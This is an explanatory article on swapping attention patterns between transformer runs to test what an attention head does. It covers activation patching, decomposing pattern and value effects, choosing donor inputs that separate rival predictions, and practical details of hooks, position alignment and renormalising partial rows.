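# Swapping Attention Patterns to Test What an Attention Head Does, and How the Choice of Donor Input Can Mislead

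## What an attention pattern is and what swapping it changes

In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position in a text to another. For every position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and they determine how much the head copies from each position. In a pattern swap, a researcher runs the model on one input but replaces one head's attention pattern with the pattern that the same head produced on another input. The researcher changes nothing else and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Pattern swapping is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal computations produce a model's behaviour.

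### Tokens, the residual stream and heads

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Colosseum" may become "Co", "los", "se" and "um"). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, then revises these vectors layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of this process. Each position has a running total, called the residual stream, which begins as the token's own vector. Each layer takes the total so far as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

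Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention layers do the adding. MLPs work within a single position, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. Programmers usually write the layer's output as one large multiplication over all its heads, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals a sum of contributions, one per head, so we can alter one head and leave the others in its layer unchanged.

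### How a head arrives at its pattern and its output

Let x_j denote the residual stream at position j at the start of the layer. The head uses learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors from x_j: a query q_j = W_Q x_j, a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j. Loosely, the query describes what kind of position the head should attend to from position j, the key describes position j for matching against queries, and the value is what the head would copy from position j if it attended there.

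To determine how much position i reads from position j, the head multiplies the query at i with the key at j, number by number, sums the products, and divides the sum by a constant. The result is an attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. For example, scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become roughly 7, 2 and 1, which give weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the weights for position i always sum to one, raising one score lowers the weights of all the other positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that explaining why a head reads one position may therefore require explaining why it does not read another.

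The weights form a grid, the attention pattern A, in which A_ij is the share of its reading that the head does at position j on behalf of position i. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, and a fourth matrix, the output projection W_O, converts the average into something the residual stream can take up:

head output at i = W_O × (sum over j of A_ij v_j)

Queries and keys appear in this formula only through A, which sets where the head reads. What the head moves from those positions is a separate factor, so a researcher can replace either one without changing the other.

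### Why looking at a pattern is not enough

Attention patterns are easy to draw as a heat map or as lines between words, so *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) treats the pattern as the legible half of a head. It treats the values as the opaque half, because the coordinates of a value vector need not match anything a person can name. Early work on transformers relied heavily on pictures of attention patterns. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how researchers found heads linking verbs to their objects, or "her" to "lawyer", and came to treat the pictures as explanations of what the model was doing.

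But a picture of an attention pattern shows only which words a head attends to. The value vector at a heavily weighted word may contain nothing that later layers use, or another head may supply the same information. Two groups tested the assumption that heavily weighted words matter to the output in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained models. They also searched for and found weights as different as possible from the learned ones that left the prediction practically unchanged. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith found many cases in which the highest attention weights had little effect on the model's decision. Kadem and Zheng cite a similar result from removing whole heads, in which heads that put high weight on adjacent words were among the least important.

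Attention patterns can still matter, despite these findings. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova noted that the debate had mostly examined an older type of network on text classification, where random attention weights do little harm. They also noted that uniform weights badly damage a translation model. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues altered a model's internal state at one of ten positions and asked it to name the position. When they forced one or two heads to attend next to a different candidate position, that position became the most frequent answer in all three models they tried, though less reliably in one. They set the attention directly and used no donor pattern. Whether a given head's attention pattern matters has to be tested for each head by changing the pattern.

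Bastings and Filippova also report the objection that a causal explanation requires changing one variable while keeping all others fixed, which is impossible for attention in a deep network. This is only partly right for a pattern swap, which holds fixed the head's value vectors and everything the model computed before the pattern. Later states do change, but those changes are the effect under study. The objection still applies in that a swap may combine a pattern and values that never occur together, since in an ordinary run both come from the same residual stream.

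### Activation patching

The pattern swap is a special case of activation patching. An activation is any intermediate result in the model's computation, such as a head's output or its attention pattern. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one input, the donor, and saves an activation. The researcher then runs the model on a second input, the recipient, overwrites the corresponding activation with the saved one during the run, and compares the result with an unmodified run on the recipient.

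*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with "The Louvre is in" as donor and "The Colosseum is in" as recipient. If copying the output of some MLP layer shifts the model from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. The prompts share the same language and grammar, so the patch mostly doesn't affect the parts of the model that handle those. If the donor were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt.

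The direction of copying also determines what the experiment tests. If we copy an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it, we test whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the activation is necessary. If two heads do the same job, either may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

To measure the effect, most researchers use the logit difference, which is the model's score for one answer minus its score for a rival, here "Rome" minus "Paris". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a component that favours city names in general, cancels out. Each component adds to the residual stream, and the logits are nearly a linear function of that stream, so a component's contribution changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the other components have added. Its effect on probability,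 by contrast, depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They also advise checking each answer's score separately, because a patch that damages the model can lower the score of the answer the model had favoured and so look like support for the rival.

The technique took shape between about 2019 and 2022, under names such as causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention and causal tracing. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it in 2020 to study gender bias in language models, and Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to locate where a model recalls facts. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed a precursor of the pattern swap as a thought experiment to show that patterns and values could be studied separately. The model is run once to collect every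 head's pattern, then run again with those patterns imposed. Neel Nanda described "attention pattern patching" in the 2023 post *Attribution Patching*, remarking that the idea was obvious but that he had not explicitly seen anyone do it. His version patches the weight for one pair of positions at a time, whereas a pattern swap replaces the whole pattern.

### What a pattern swap changes

Let v stand for all of a head's value vectors stacked together, so that A v is the head's result at every position before the output projection. In the untouched recipient run the head produces A_recipient v_recipient. After a pattern swap it produces A_donor v_recipient. The difference is

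(A_donor − A_recipient) v_recipient

and W_O, a fixed matrix, carries this difference into the residual stream.

No value vector from the donor appears here. After the swap the head still outputs an average of the recipient's own value vectors, only with different weights. If the donor is about the Louvre and the recipient never mentions it, a pattern swap cannot bring in the Louvre, although an output swap, which replaces the head's pattern and values together, could. When a pattern swap does change the answer because the head now reads a different, predicted position, the change is a case of rerouting. (An unfamiliar pattern can also upset the model without rerouting anything useful.)

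Every row of both patterns sums to one, so every row of their difference sums to zero. The swap therefore moves weight between positions without changing the total, and it affects the head's output only through differences between value vectors. If two positions hold the same value vector, moving all the weight from one to the other has no effect, even if the change looks large in a heat map. This is one way that very different patterns can yield the same prediction, a result Jain and Wallace observed.

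The formula also leaves out where the donor's pattern came from. Kamath and colleagues describe a model that completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier method, which held the patterns fixed, showed that the model had attended to "Sally" but not why it had attended to that word rather than another. A pattern swap has the same limitation, because it inserts the pattern produced by the donor's queries and keys without explaining how those queries and keys arose.

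### Splitting an output swap into three parts

An output swap changes the pattern and the values at once. Define

a = A_donor − A_recipient
b = v_donor − v_recipient

and assume for the moment that the two inputs have the same length, so that their positions line up. The head's result goes from A_recipient v_recipient to (A_recipient + a)(v_recipient + b). Multiplying out and subtracting the starting point gives

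a v_recipient + A_recipient b + a b

The first part is the effect of the pattern swap. The second is the effect of using the donor's values with the head's original attention pattern. The third, the interaction, arises where the head's attention to a position changes and the value at that position changes too. Neither a pattern swap nor a value swap includes the interaction, so their effects may not add up to the effect of the output swap. This follows from the arithmetic of the head's own output, before any later layer responds.

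Suppose a toy model reads three-token prompts, such as "cat dog first", and should answer with the word in the position that the last token names. One head, attending from the last position, produces the answer. We can represent each value vector by a single number, the amount it would add to the logit difference ("cat" minus "dog") if the head gave it a weight of one. Let these numbers be +4 for "cat", −4 for "dog" and 0 for "first" or "second". The head's weights on the three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when the prompt ends in "first", and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 when it ends in "second".

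With "cat dog first" as recipient, the head contributes 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × (−4) + 0.1 × 0 = 2.0 in favour of "cat". Now take "dog cat second" as donor. The answer is again "cat", and the head again contributes 2.0. Here a is (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and b is (−8, 8, 0), so the three parts are:

- pattern: −0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = −4
- values: 0.7 × (−8) + 0.2 × 8 = −4
- interaction: (−0.5) × (−8) + 0.5 × 8 = +8

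Each change alone reverses the head's vote from +2 to −2. Both together leave it where it was. The same sums for two other donors complete the picture:

| Donor (recipient: "cat dog first") | Pattern | Values | Interaction | Output swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat dog second" | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| "dog cat first" | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| "dog cat second" | −4 | −4 | +8 | 0 |

An output swap gives the same result for the first and second donors, even though one changes where the head reads and the other changes only what it finds there. With the third donor, an output swap makes the head look idle, although it supplies the answer in both runs. The top row has a zero for values because each position in language models of this kind draws only on itself and earlier positions, so two prompts that differ only in their last token give identical value vectors at every position before it.

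Interactions also occur in real models. Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, study models that handle images and text, comparing a head's output with and without worked examples placed before the question. They derive the same split, plus a fourth term for what the head reads from the extra tokens. They conclude that the examples change where the head attends and the values it reads there in a coupled way, so they adjust both together when they try to reproduce the effect without the examples. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) compares patches to a head's keys, to its values and to both. It finds an interaction in the model's final scores as well, because changing where the head attends alters the effect of changing the values at the same time.

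Some studies keep the two interventions separate. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses a key patch, which recomputes a head's scores for the image tokens from the recipient's query and the donor's keys, and a value patch, which keeps the recipient's own attention weights. The value patch corresponds to the second part of the split. The key patch is similar to the pattern swap but not identical, since it keeps the recipient's query. A researcher could also report only two parts by counting the interaction as part of the value effect. This is algebraically valid but can change the conclusion. For the third donor in the table, it would change the value effect from −4 to +4.

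After the head, effects depart further from simple addition because later layers rescale the residual stream, MLPs respond to it non-linearly, and later heads compute new patterns from it. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a pattern swap raised the probability of the correct option by 42.10 percentage points, and an output swap of the same head raised it by 47.28. The 5.18-point difference includes the effect of the values, their interaction with the pattern, and the effects of later layers, so it doesn't measure the contribution of the values alone.

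## Predicting the outcomes before the swap

When a pattern swap changes a model's answer, we learn only that the head's pattern can affect the answer. Almost any interference with a head that matters will change some answers. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) predicted the new answer that each of 256 swaps should produce, then swapped the patterns of sixteen heads in a language model. As a check, they also inserted patterns from the wrong stage of the model's computation. With those patterns, the model gave its original answer in only 137 cases, down from 252, but it never gave the predicted new answer. Someone counting only changed answers would have recorded a success in nearly half the cases.

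To avoid this, a researcher can write down beforehand which answer each rival explanation predicts, and choose inputs for which those answers differ.

### One example with four outcomes

Suppose a model can complete lists. The recipient prompt is "FIRST: red, blue, green =", with the answer "red", and the donor prompt is "LAST: pink, grey, gold =", with the answer "gold". A researcher suspects that one head, attending from the "=" sign, selects the position of the item to copy. The head puts most of its attention weight on the first item in the recipient's run and on the third item in the donor's run.

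The model produces its answer at the "=" sign, so the researcher swaps only the final row of the pattern, which holds the weights for that position. After the swap, the head puts most of its weight on the recipient's third item, whose value vector is still the one for "green". If the suspicion is right, the model should answer "green", which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

| Explanation | Answer with donor "LAST: pink, grey, gold =" | Answer with donor "LAST: red, blue, green =" |
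|---|---|---|
| The head selects the position to copy | green | green |
| The swap had no effect | red | red |
| Content from the donor leaked in | gold | green |
| The swap damaged the model | anything else | anything else |

The right-hand column shows why the donor needs its own items. If the donor lists the same colours in the same order, its own answer is "green", so a leak and rerouting would give the same result. Shuffling the colours helps only partly. With "LAST: green, red, blue =" as donor, a leak would give "blue", but so would a head that attended to the recipient's second item by mistake. "Gold" appears nowhere in the recipient, so if the model outputs it, it most likely came from the donor.

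In a correctly coded pattern swap, "gold" should almost never appear, because no value vector comes from the donor. If it does, the first thing to suspect is a programming error that replaced the head's whole output. An output swap on the same two prompts should give "gold" if the head supplies the answer, so it is a useful companion run.

An answer of "red" doesn't rule out that the head helps select the item, because other heads may be selecting the same one. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* that altering a single head was often too weak to change Llama-70B's answer, because other heads and backup mechanisms can counteract the change. They replaced the head's query, not its pattern, but the same mechanisms can counteract a pattern swap in one head.

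Answers outside the three predictions also deserve a closer look. "Blue" may only mean that the donor's row was split between the second and third items, whereas a comma or an unrelated word points to real damage. (Damage can also show up in the model's internal numbers while the answer still looks fine.)

The researcher needs two more runs, both without a swap. One uses the prompt "LAST: red, blue, green =" to confirm that the model answers "green". If the model can't do that task normally, its failure to say "green" after the swap is not evidence about the head. The other uses the recipient prompt with many different colours to measure how often the model picks the third item by mistake.

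### How others have separated the answers

Scoring three answers in this way goes back at least to *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023), which splits each prompt into a context, such as a story, and a request, such as a question about the city in the story. It scores the recipient's answer, the donor's answer, and the hybrid, which is the answer to the donor's request in the recipient's context. In the colour example, the request is "FIRST" or "LAST" and the context is the list.

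Their patch replaced the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, so it is not a pattern swap. In Pythia-2.8b, all three answers appeared. Patches before layer 13 did not change the answer, patches at layers 15 and 16 gave the hybrid as reliably as the model answers ordinary questions, and patches after layer 27 gave the donor's answer. If the hybrid and the donor's answer had been the same word, the middle and late layers would have looked alike, and the experiment would not have shown where the model retrieves the answer from the story.

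Variengien and Winsor also constrained their data so that every request made sense for every context and no two different requests had the same answer in the same context. For colour lists, that rules out "FIRST: red, blue, red =", because the first and third colours are the same.

When several mechanisms could be at work, each should predict a different answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models recall who goes with what. In their example, the recipient input pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor input, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. They copied the residual stream at the last position from donor to recipient. If the copied state specifies a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item. If it specifies the name, the model should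 answer "ale", and if it points directly at the answer word, "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer should still be "tea".

The researchers acknowledge one gap in this design. "Pie" is also the donor's answer, so getting "pie" can't distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the finished answer, and they needed a separate experiment to do so. They also kept a category for answers that no mechanism predicted. In lists of twenty groups, position accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list, and many of the unpredicted answers were close neighbours of the item at the predicted position. If the researchers had dismissed those answers as damage, they would have missed that the model's positional signal becomes imprecise in the middle of the list.

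The closest published match to the colour example is the experiment by Wu and colleagues on Ouro-2.6B, a looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times. They fine-tuned it to follow a letter as it passes between ten people ("Alice passes the letter to Bob") and added a learned linear map between loops so that it could follow eight transfers. From one starting person, the donor and the recipient share the first seven transfers, but the eighth leads to person D in the donor and person E in the recipient. The recipient's own question starts from a different person and has the answer B. Swapping in the donor's patterns should therefore make the heads follow the donor's route while reading the recipient's text, which gives E.

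| What they replaced in the sixteen heads | B (recipient's answer) | E (rerouted) | D (donor's answer) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pattern | 37 | 182 | 0 | 37 |
| Whole output | 5 | 7 | 240 | 4 |
| Pattern, from the wrong loop | 137 | 0 | 3 | 116 |

The pattern swap never produced the donor's answer and the output swap nearly always did, which is strong evidence that the patterns select what these heads read. The 74 pattern swaps that failed show that the patterns of these sixteen heads don't determine the answer on their own. Wu and colleagues also confirmed that the model could reach E normally. When they put the donor's starting person into the recipient's text, the model answered E in 251 of 256 cases.

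They also have single-head results from much smaller two-layer models trained to follow paths through graphs. Swapping one head's pattern at the answer position gave the rerouted answer in 77.8% of cases. This figure averages three models, which they selected for how the models' predictions progressed, and covers only pairs of inputs that the model had read correctly before the swap.

### Installing a pattern and holding it fixed

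The swaps so far put a donor's pattern into an otherwise untouched recipient. This tests whether the pattern is enough to produce the change. To test whether a change in the pattern is necessary, the researcher has to alter something earlier in the computation while holding the pattern fixed.

In the colour example, the researcher could replace the recipient's early-layer state at "FIRST" with the early-layer state at "LAST" from a run on "LAST: red, blue, green =". Suppose the recipient now answers "green". The researcher then repeats the run but holds the head's final row at the weights it had before the change. If the answer goes back to "red", the instruction was acting through that row. If it stays "green", the instruction reached the output by another route.

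| | Head has its original row | Head has the changed row |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction unchanged | Ordinary run: red | Installing: green if the row is enough |
| Instruction changed | Holding fixed: red if the row is needed | Altered run: green |

The two tests can give different results. When two heads do the same job, installing the new row in one gives "green", but holding one fixed doesn't bring back "red". If both heads have to change to alter the answer, holding either one fixed brings back "red", but installing the new row in only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call these OR and AND arrangements. For patches of whole activations, they show that a test of sufficiency finds every component of an OR arrangement but only some of an AND arrangement, while a test of necessity does the opposite.

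Wu and colleagues report both tests for Ouro, using one prompt with and without the linear map. The model answered 251 of 256 eight-step questions correctly with the map and none without it. Installing the sixteen heads' patterns from the run with the map into the run without it raised the score to 248. Holding the heads to their patterns from the run without the map lowered the score in the run with the map to zero. So on this task, the map's benefit depended on these patterns, and the patterns alone reproduced nearly all of it.

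Results were more mixed in their small graph models, where installing the map raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6% and holding it fixed lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%. Part of the map's effect must therefore have come through other paths. Sun and colleagues also ran both tests on heads involved in persuasion.

### He and Wu's protocol

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) combine the three-answer design with both of these tests. They first tried the design on networks whose computation they already knew. They study Global Workspace Theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared channel broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it, and they wanted to know what a network's modules do with a broadcast message.

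In their example, one module (the source) holds the facts about who has each object, and another (the receiver) holds the facts about where each person is. The question is "Where is the football?" According to the recipient input, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. According to the donor input, it is with Bill in the kitchen. He and Wu replace the source's message with the one it sent on the donor input. The predictions are:

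- "room" if the receiver ignores the message (the counterpart of "red")
- "kitchen" if the message already contains the donor's finished answer and the receiver passes it on (the counterpart of "gold")
- "hospital" if the message names Bill and the receiver looks him up among its own facts (the counterpart of "green")

They used only cases where the three answers differ, and chose them based on the facts in the inputs, not the model's answers. Replacing a message changes its whole content, so this step is closer to an output swap than to a pattern swap.

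The calibration used two kinds of small network, with two networks of each kind. In the relaying networks, the part that writes the answer had access only to the source's message, so the source had to compute the answer and the receiver could only relay it. In the recombining networks, the source sent information about the person and the receiver looked up the place. All four networks answered every test question correctly, cutting the channel badly damaged the performance of all four, and replacing the message changed every answer. Those three measures did not distinguish the two kinds, but the three-answer test did. Each relaying network gave the donor's answer in all 1,024 cases, while each recombining network gave the hybrid answer in all 1,024.

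The architecture of these networks allowed only one kind of computation, so the calibration is clean but easy. A harder case comes from two trained models that differ only in their training data. When the donor's own answer was the same as the hybrid answer, both models switched to it in 512 of 512 cases, so the test could not distinguish them. When the two answers differed, one model always gave the donor's answer and the other always gave the hybrid. Only the donor changed between the experiments, so the choice of donor determined whether the difference was visible. Using "LAST: red, blue, green =" as the donor can hide such a difference in the same way.

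He and Wu then asked how the message has its effect. In their main 6.9-million-parameter models, replacing one message gave the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases, compared with 9 without the replacement. They suspected that the message changes what the receiver looks up, so they intervened on the receiver's queries. Holding the queries at their original values undid the change in 2,047 cases. Installing only the changed queries, with the original message in place, reproduced the change in 2,047 cases.

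Changing the query might still disturb the model in some general way and produce the right answer by chance. The experiment therefore included a second donor, in which the football went to a third person, Cara. With the queries from that run installed, the model gave the location that the recipient's facts assigned to Cara in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without intervention. For the colour list, an equivalent donor would be one such as "MIDDLE: pink, grey, gold =", which should change the answer to "blue".

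Their last experiment involves attention patterns and uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. The model first answered a question about ownership with a name. It then saw a table of names and locker codes and had to give the code for the name in its previous answer. He and Wu replaced the layer 4 residual stream at that name with the one from a donor run in which the answer was a different name. The model gave the hybrid answer, which is the code that the recipient's table lists for the donor's name, in 71 of 128 cases, compared with 12 without any intervention. It gave the donor's own code in 11 cases, compared with 5 without any intervention.

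In all, the replacement changed 72 answers. For these, He and Wu intervened on the attention rows of the answer position and let the value vectors take whatever values the run gave them:

| Intervention on the 72 changed cases | Cases with the expected result |
|---|---|
| Hold the original rows fixed while the name is replaced | 71 return to the original answer |
| Install the changed rows with the original name in place | 71 give the changed answer |
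| Both of the above | 70 |
| Both, with random rows that differ from the originals by as much | 2 |
| Both, in layers 5 to 12 | 0 |
| Restore the original values but keep the changed rows | 18 return to the original answer |

This is good evidence that the replaced name acts by changing where the answer position reads. But the intervention covered the rows in all eight layers from 20 to 27 together, so it doesn't show that any one head causes the effect. The near-perfect scores also apply only to the 72 answers that changed. Of those, 59 became the hybrid and 13 became something else. The installing test counts matching the changed answer as a success in either case. The installed rows came from a run on the recipient's own prompt with one state altered, which is a gentler test than taking a row from a different task, as the colour example does.

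### Where the pattern came from

Neither test shows how the head computed its pattern, because both use attention weights from an earlier run. In the colour example, we would expect "green" both from a head that attends to the last item and from one that attends to the third. Both heads produce the same row on a three-item list, and the swap transfers only that row.

Replacing the query intervenes one step earlier than replacing the pattern, so the head computes new weights by matching the donor's query against the recipient's keys. Sen Sharma and colleagues did this with lists that had no items in common. For example, the task might be to find a fruit in the donor's list and a vehicle in the recipient's list, which also contained a fruit. After the replacement, the head attended to the recipient's fruit wherever it was in the list, whereas a pattern swap would have directed attention to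 the position of the donor's fruit, regardless of which item the recipient had there.

When they replaced the queries of a whole set of such heads, the model ranked the right item highest in 86% of cases. But they compared only items from the recipient's list, so this score would not show whether the model preferred an item from the donor, or was so damaged that it preferred an unrelated word.

The method worked poorly when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute this to a different strategy, in which the model marks each item as matching or not while reading it, so the later query matters less. The colour prompts also put the instruction first. A model could therefore mark "red" as the first item while reading the list, or choose the item later using the query at the "=" sign. The pattern swap would give "green" in both cases.

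To tell such routes apart, a researcher has to analyse the queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues did this for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered with "B". Their earlier method, which held attention patterns fixed, had traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options. They then broke down the attention scores and found that the heads read that option rather than the others because its keys carried a signal that marks correct answers.

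## Carrying out the swap

A pattern swap takes three runs of the model: one on the donor, one on the recipient without changes, and one on the recipient with the donor's pattern in place. The code is short. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how much of the pattern to replace, making sure positions in the two prompts correspond, and measuring the result.

### The procedure in steps

In the colour example from the previous section, the recipient is "FIRST: red, blue, green =", the donor is "LAST: pink, grey, gold =", and the researcher predicts that the swap will produce "green".

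1. Split both prompts into tokens and check that corresponding items have the same positions.
2. Run the model on the donor and store the head's attention weights.
3. Run the model on the recipient without changing anything, and store the scores of the candidate answers.
4. Run the model on the recipient again. Once the softmax has produced the head's weights, and before the head multiplies them by the value vectors, replace them with the donor's.
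5. Let the head average the recipient's value vectors with the new weights, and let every later layer compute as usual.
6. Compare the scores from steps 3 and 5.

In pseudocode:

```
donor_pattern = run(donor).pattern[layer, head]
before = run(recipient).logits

def swap(pattern):            # called right after the softmax
    pattern[head, last_row] = donor_pattern[last_row]
    return pattern

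after = run(recipient, edit_pattern={layer: swap}).logits

effect = (after["green"] - after["red"])
       - (before["green"] - before["red"])
```

Programmers call a function like `swap` a hook. The software calls it in the middle of a run, passes it an activation, and continues with whatever the function returns. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability library, includes a hook of a few lines that swaps a head's whole pattern. (Using the recipient as its own donor should change nothing, which is a quick test of the code.)

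The hook works only if the model builds the full attention pattern in memory. Faster implementations of attention often compute a head's output without storing that pattern, so the hook has nothing to overwrite. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* therefore uses the slower "eager" implementation, which exposes every attention weight.

Step 5 lets the later layers respond to the swap because their responses are part of the effect. A researcher who froze them would measure only the head's direct contribution to the final scores.

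### One row or the whole pattern

The pseudocode replaces only the last row of the attention pattern, which determines where the head attends from the "=" sign. The TransformerLens hook replaces every row, so it also changes the head's output at earlier positions, which later heads can read.

In the colour example, the instruction comes first, so the head's rows at "red", "blue" and "green" may also differ between the two prompts. If swapping the whole pattern gives "green", the head may have selected the third item at the "=" sign, or it may have marked the items differently while the model processed the list, and another head then selected one. Swapping only the last row excludes the second explanation.

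Swapping only the final row misses heads that act earlier in the prompt. The tutorial uses GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". Swapping the whole pattern, one head at a time, had large effects for some early heads and some late ones. The early heads act at the second "John", where they detect that the name has already appeared, so replacing only their final rows would probably have had no effect. If a researcher doesn't know where a head acts, it makes sense to swap the whole pattern first and then one row at a time.

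Swapping the rows at every position has the same effect as swapping only those at the answer position if the prompts differ only in their last token, because all the earlier rows are identical. The same is true if no attention layer follows the swap, because changes at other positions can't reach the answer. Wu and colleagues, for example, replaced the patterns of all four heads at every position in the second layer of their small graph models, but that layer was the last one to run, so only the rows at the answer position could have affected the answer. When the donor runs were steered to move two steps along a path and the recipient runs to move one, the swap raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

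### Lining up the positions

Each weight in a row belongs to a numbered position. If the donor's row puts 0.7 on position 8, the swap puts 0.7 on position 8 of the recipient, whether that position holds the third colour or a comma.

The simplest solution is to write prompts that match token for token. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, the two prompts have the same length and differ only at one position, the name of a shape. Wu and colleagues describe each graph in a fixed format, so every ten-node graph takes 35 tokens. TransformerLens suggests adding filler words to even out lengths, but adding or removing a single space can change how the tokenizer splits a word, so it's worth printing the tokens of both prompts.

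Katz and Wolf (2024) faced the same constraint in *Reversed Attention* with a related method they call attention patching, which adds an averaged map to each head's pattern instead of replacing the pattern. The matrices had to be the same size, so they required all their examples to have the same length and format, and therefore tested the method on templated tasks and short trivia questions. For pattern swaps, this requirement rules out many cross-task donors, because two tasks in their natural wording rarely have the same length. Even when the lengths match, the items could still be in different places, which also makes a donor unsuitable.

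When the two prompts differ in length, a researcher can put blank padding tokens at the start of the shorter one. This lines up the final tokens, and it also lines up the colours if the only difference is a longer instruction before the list. It doesn't help if one of the colours takes two tokens. If the donor is the longer prompt, any attention weight on its extra tokens now falls on the recipient's padding, so the researcher has to move that weight elsewhere.

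Another option is to match positions by their role. If the donor's third colour spans two tokens with weights of 0.10 and 0.45, the recipient's third colour gets the sum, 0.55. If the recipient's colour is the longer one, the researcher has to decide how to divide the weight between its tokens, and the choice can affect the result because the tokens have different value vectors.

Sun and colleagues avoided the need to match columns. They compared persuasive prompts with versions in which a phrase such as "a person" replaced the name of the wrong answer in the persuasive passage. Of the 3,548 pairs they accepted, 2,362 differed in length. They first copied the output of an earlier attention layer from the donor to the recipient, but only at the answer options, whose text is the same in both prompts. The later heads then produced new attention rows within the recipient's own run, so these rows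 had the right length. Installing the rows in a fresh run on the recipient reproduced much of the effect of copying the earlier layer's output. However, the rows show how the heads respond to that copied output, which may differ from what they did in the donor's run.

### Replacing part of a row

When only part of the row corresponds, or the prediction concerns only one item, the researcher may want to replace only the weights on a span of positions. The weights in the row must still sum to one. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), which fixes the patterns of some heads permanently during training, requires this of every replacement pattern and also requires that no position read from a later one.

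Suppose the recipient gave the span a total weight of 0.40 and the donor gave it 0.55. If the researcher replaces only the span's weights with the donor's, the row sums to 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15 instead of 1. Any component that all the value vectors share is then multiplied by 1.15 in the head's output. If the answer changes, the cause may be this larger output rather than the head reading a different position.

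One remedy is to rescale the weights outside the span. Their total has to fall from 0.60 to 0.45, so the researcher multiplies each by 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The span keeps the weight it had in the donor, and the other positions keep their proportions from the recipient. Dividing the whole row by 1.15 would also restore the total, but it would reduce the span's weight to 0.48.

The alternative is to replace the scores before the softmax and let the softmax normalise them. For a complete row, this gives the same result as replacing the weights, because the softmax turns the donor's scores into the donor's weights. Replacing only a span of the row can give a very different result, because scores from two runs have no common zero point. Adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the two runs' scores can differ by an arbitrary offset.

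For example, suppose the exponentials of the scores sum to 4 inside the span and 6 outside it for the recipient, and to 5.5 and 4.5 for the donor. Pasting the donor's scores into the span gives it 5.5 / (5.5 + 6), or 0.48, of the recipient's attention. If every donor score were 2.3 higher, each exponential would be about ten times larger. The donor's attention pattern would be the same, but the span would get 55 / (55 + 6), or 0.90.

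| Method | Span | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's own row | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Donor's own row | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Paste weights only | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Paste weights, rescale the rest | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Paste scores, recompute the softmax | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| The same, with all donor scores 2.3 higher | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Rescaling the rest of the row is therefore safer when the span comes from another run. Recomputing the softmax makes more sense when a single query produces all the scores in the row, because the scores then share a scale. Recomputing is also a convenient way to stop a head from reading certain positions. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* did this by setting the scores for those positions to the lowest number the computer can represent, so that the softmax gives them a weight of zero and scales up the other weights in proportion.

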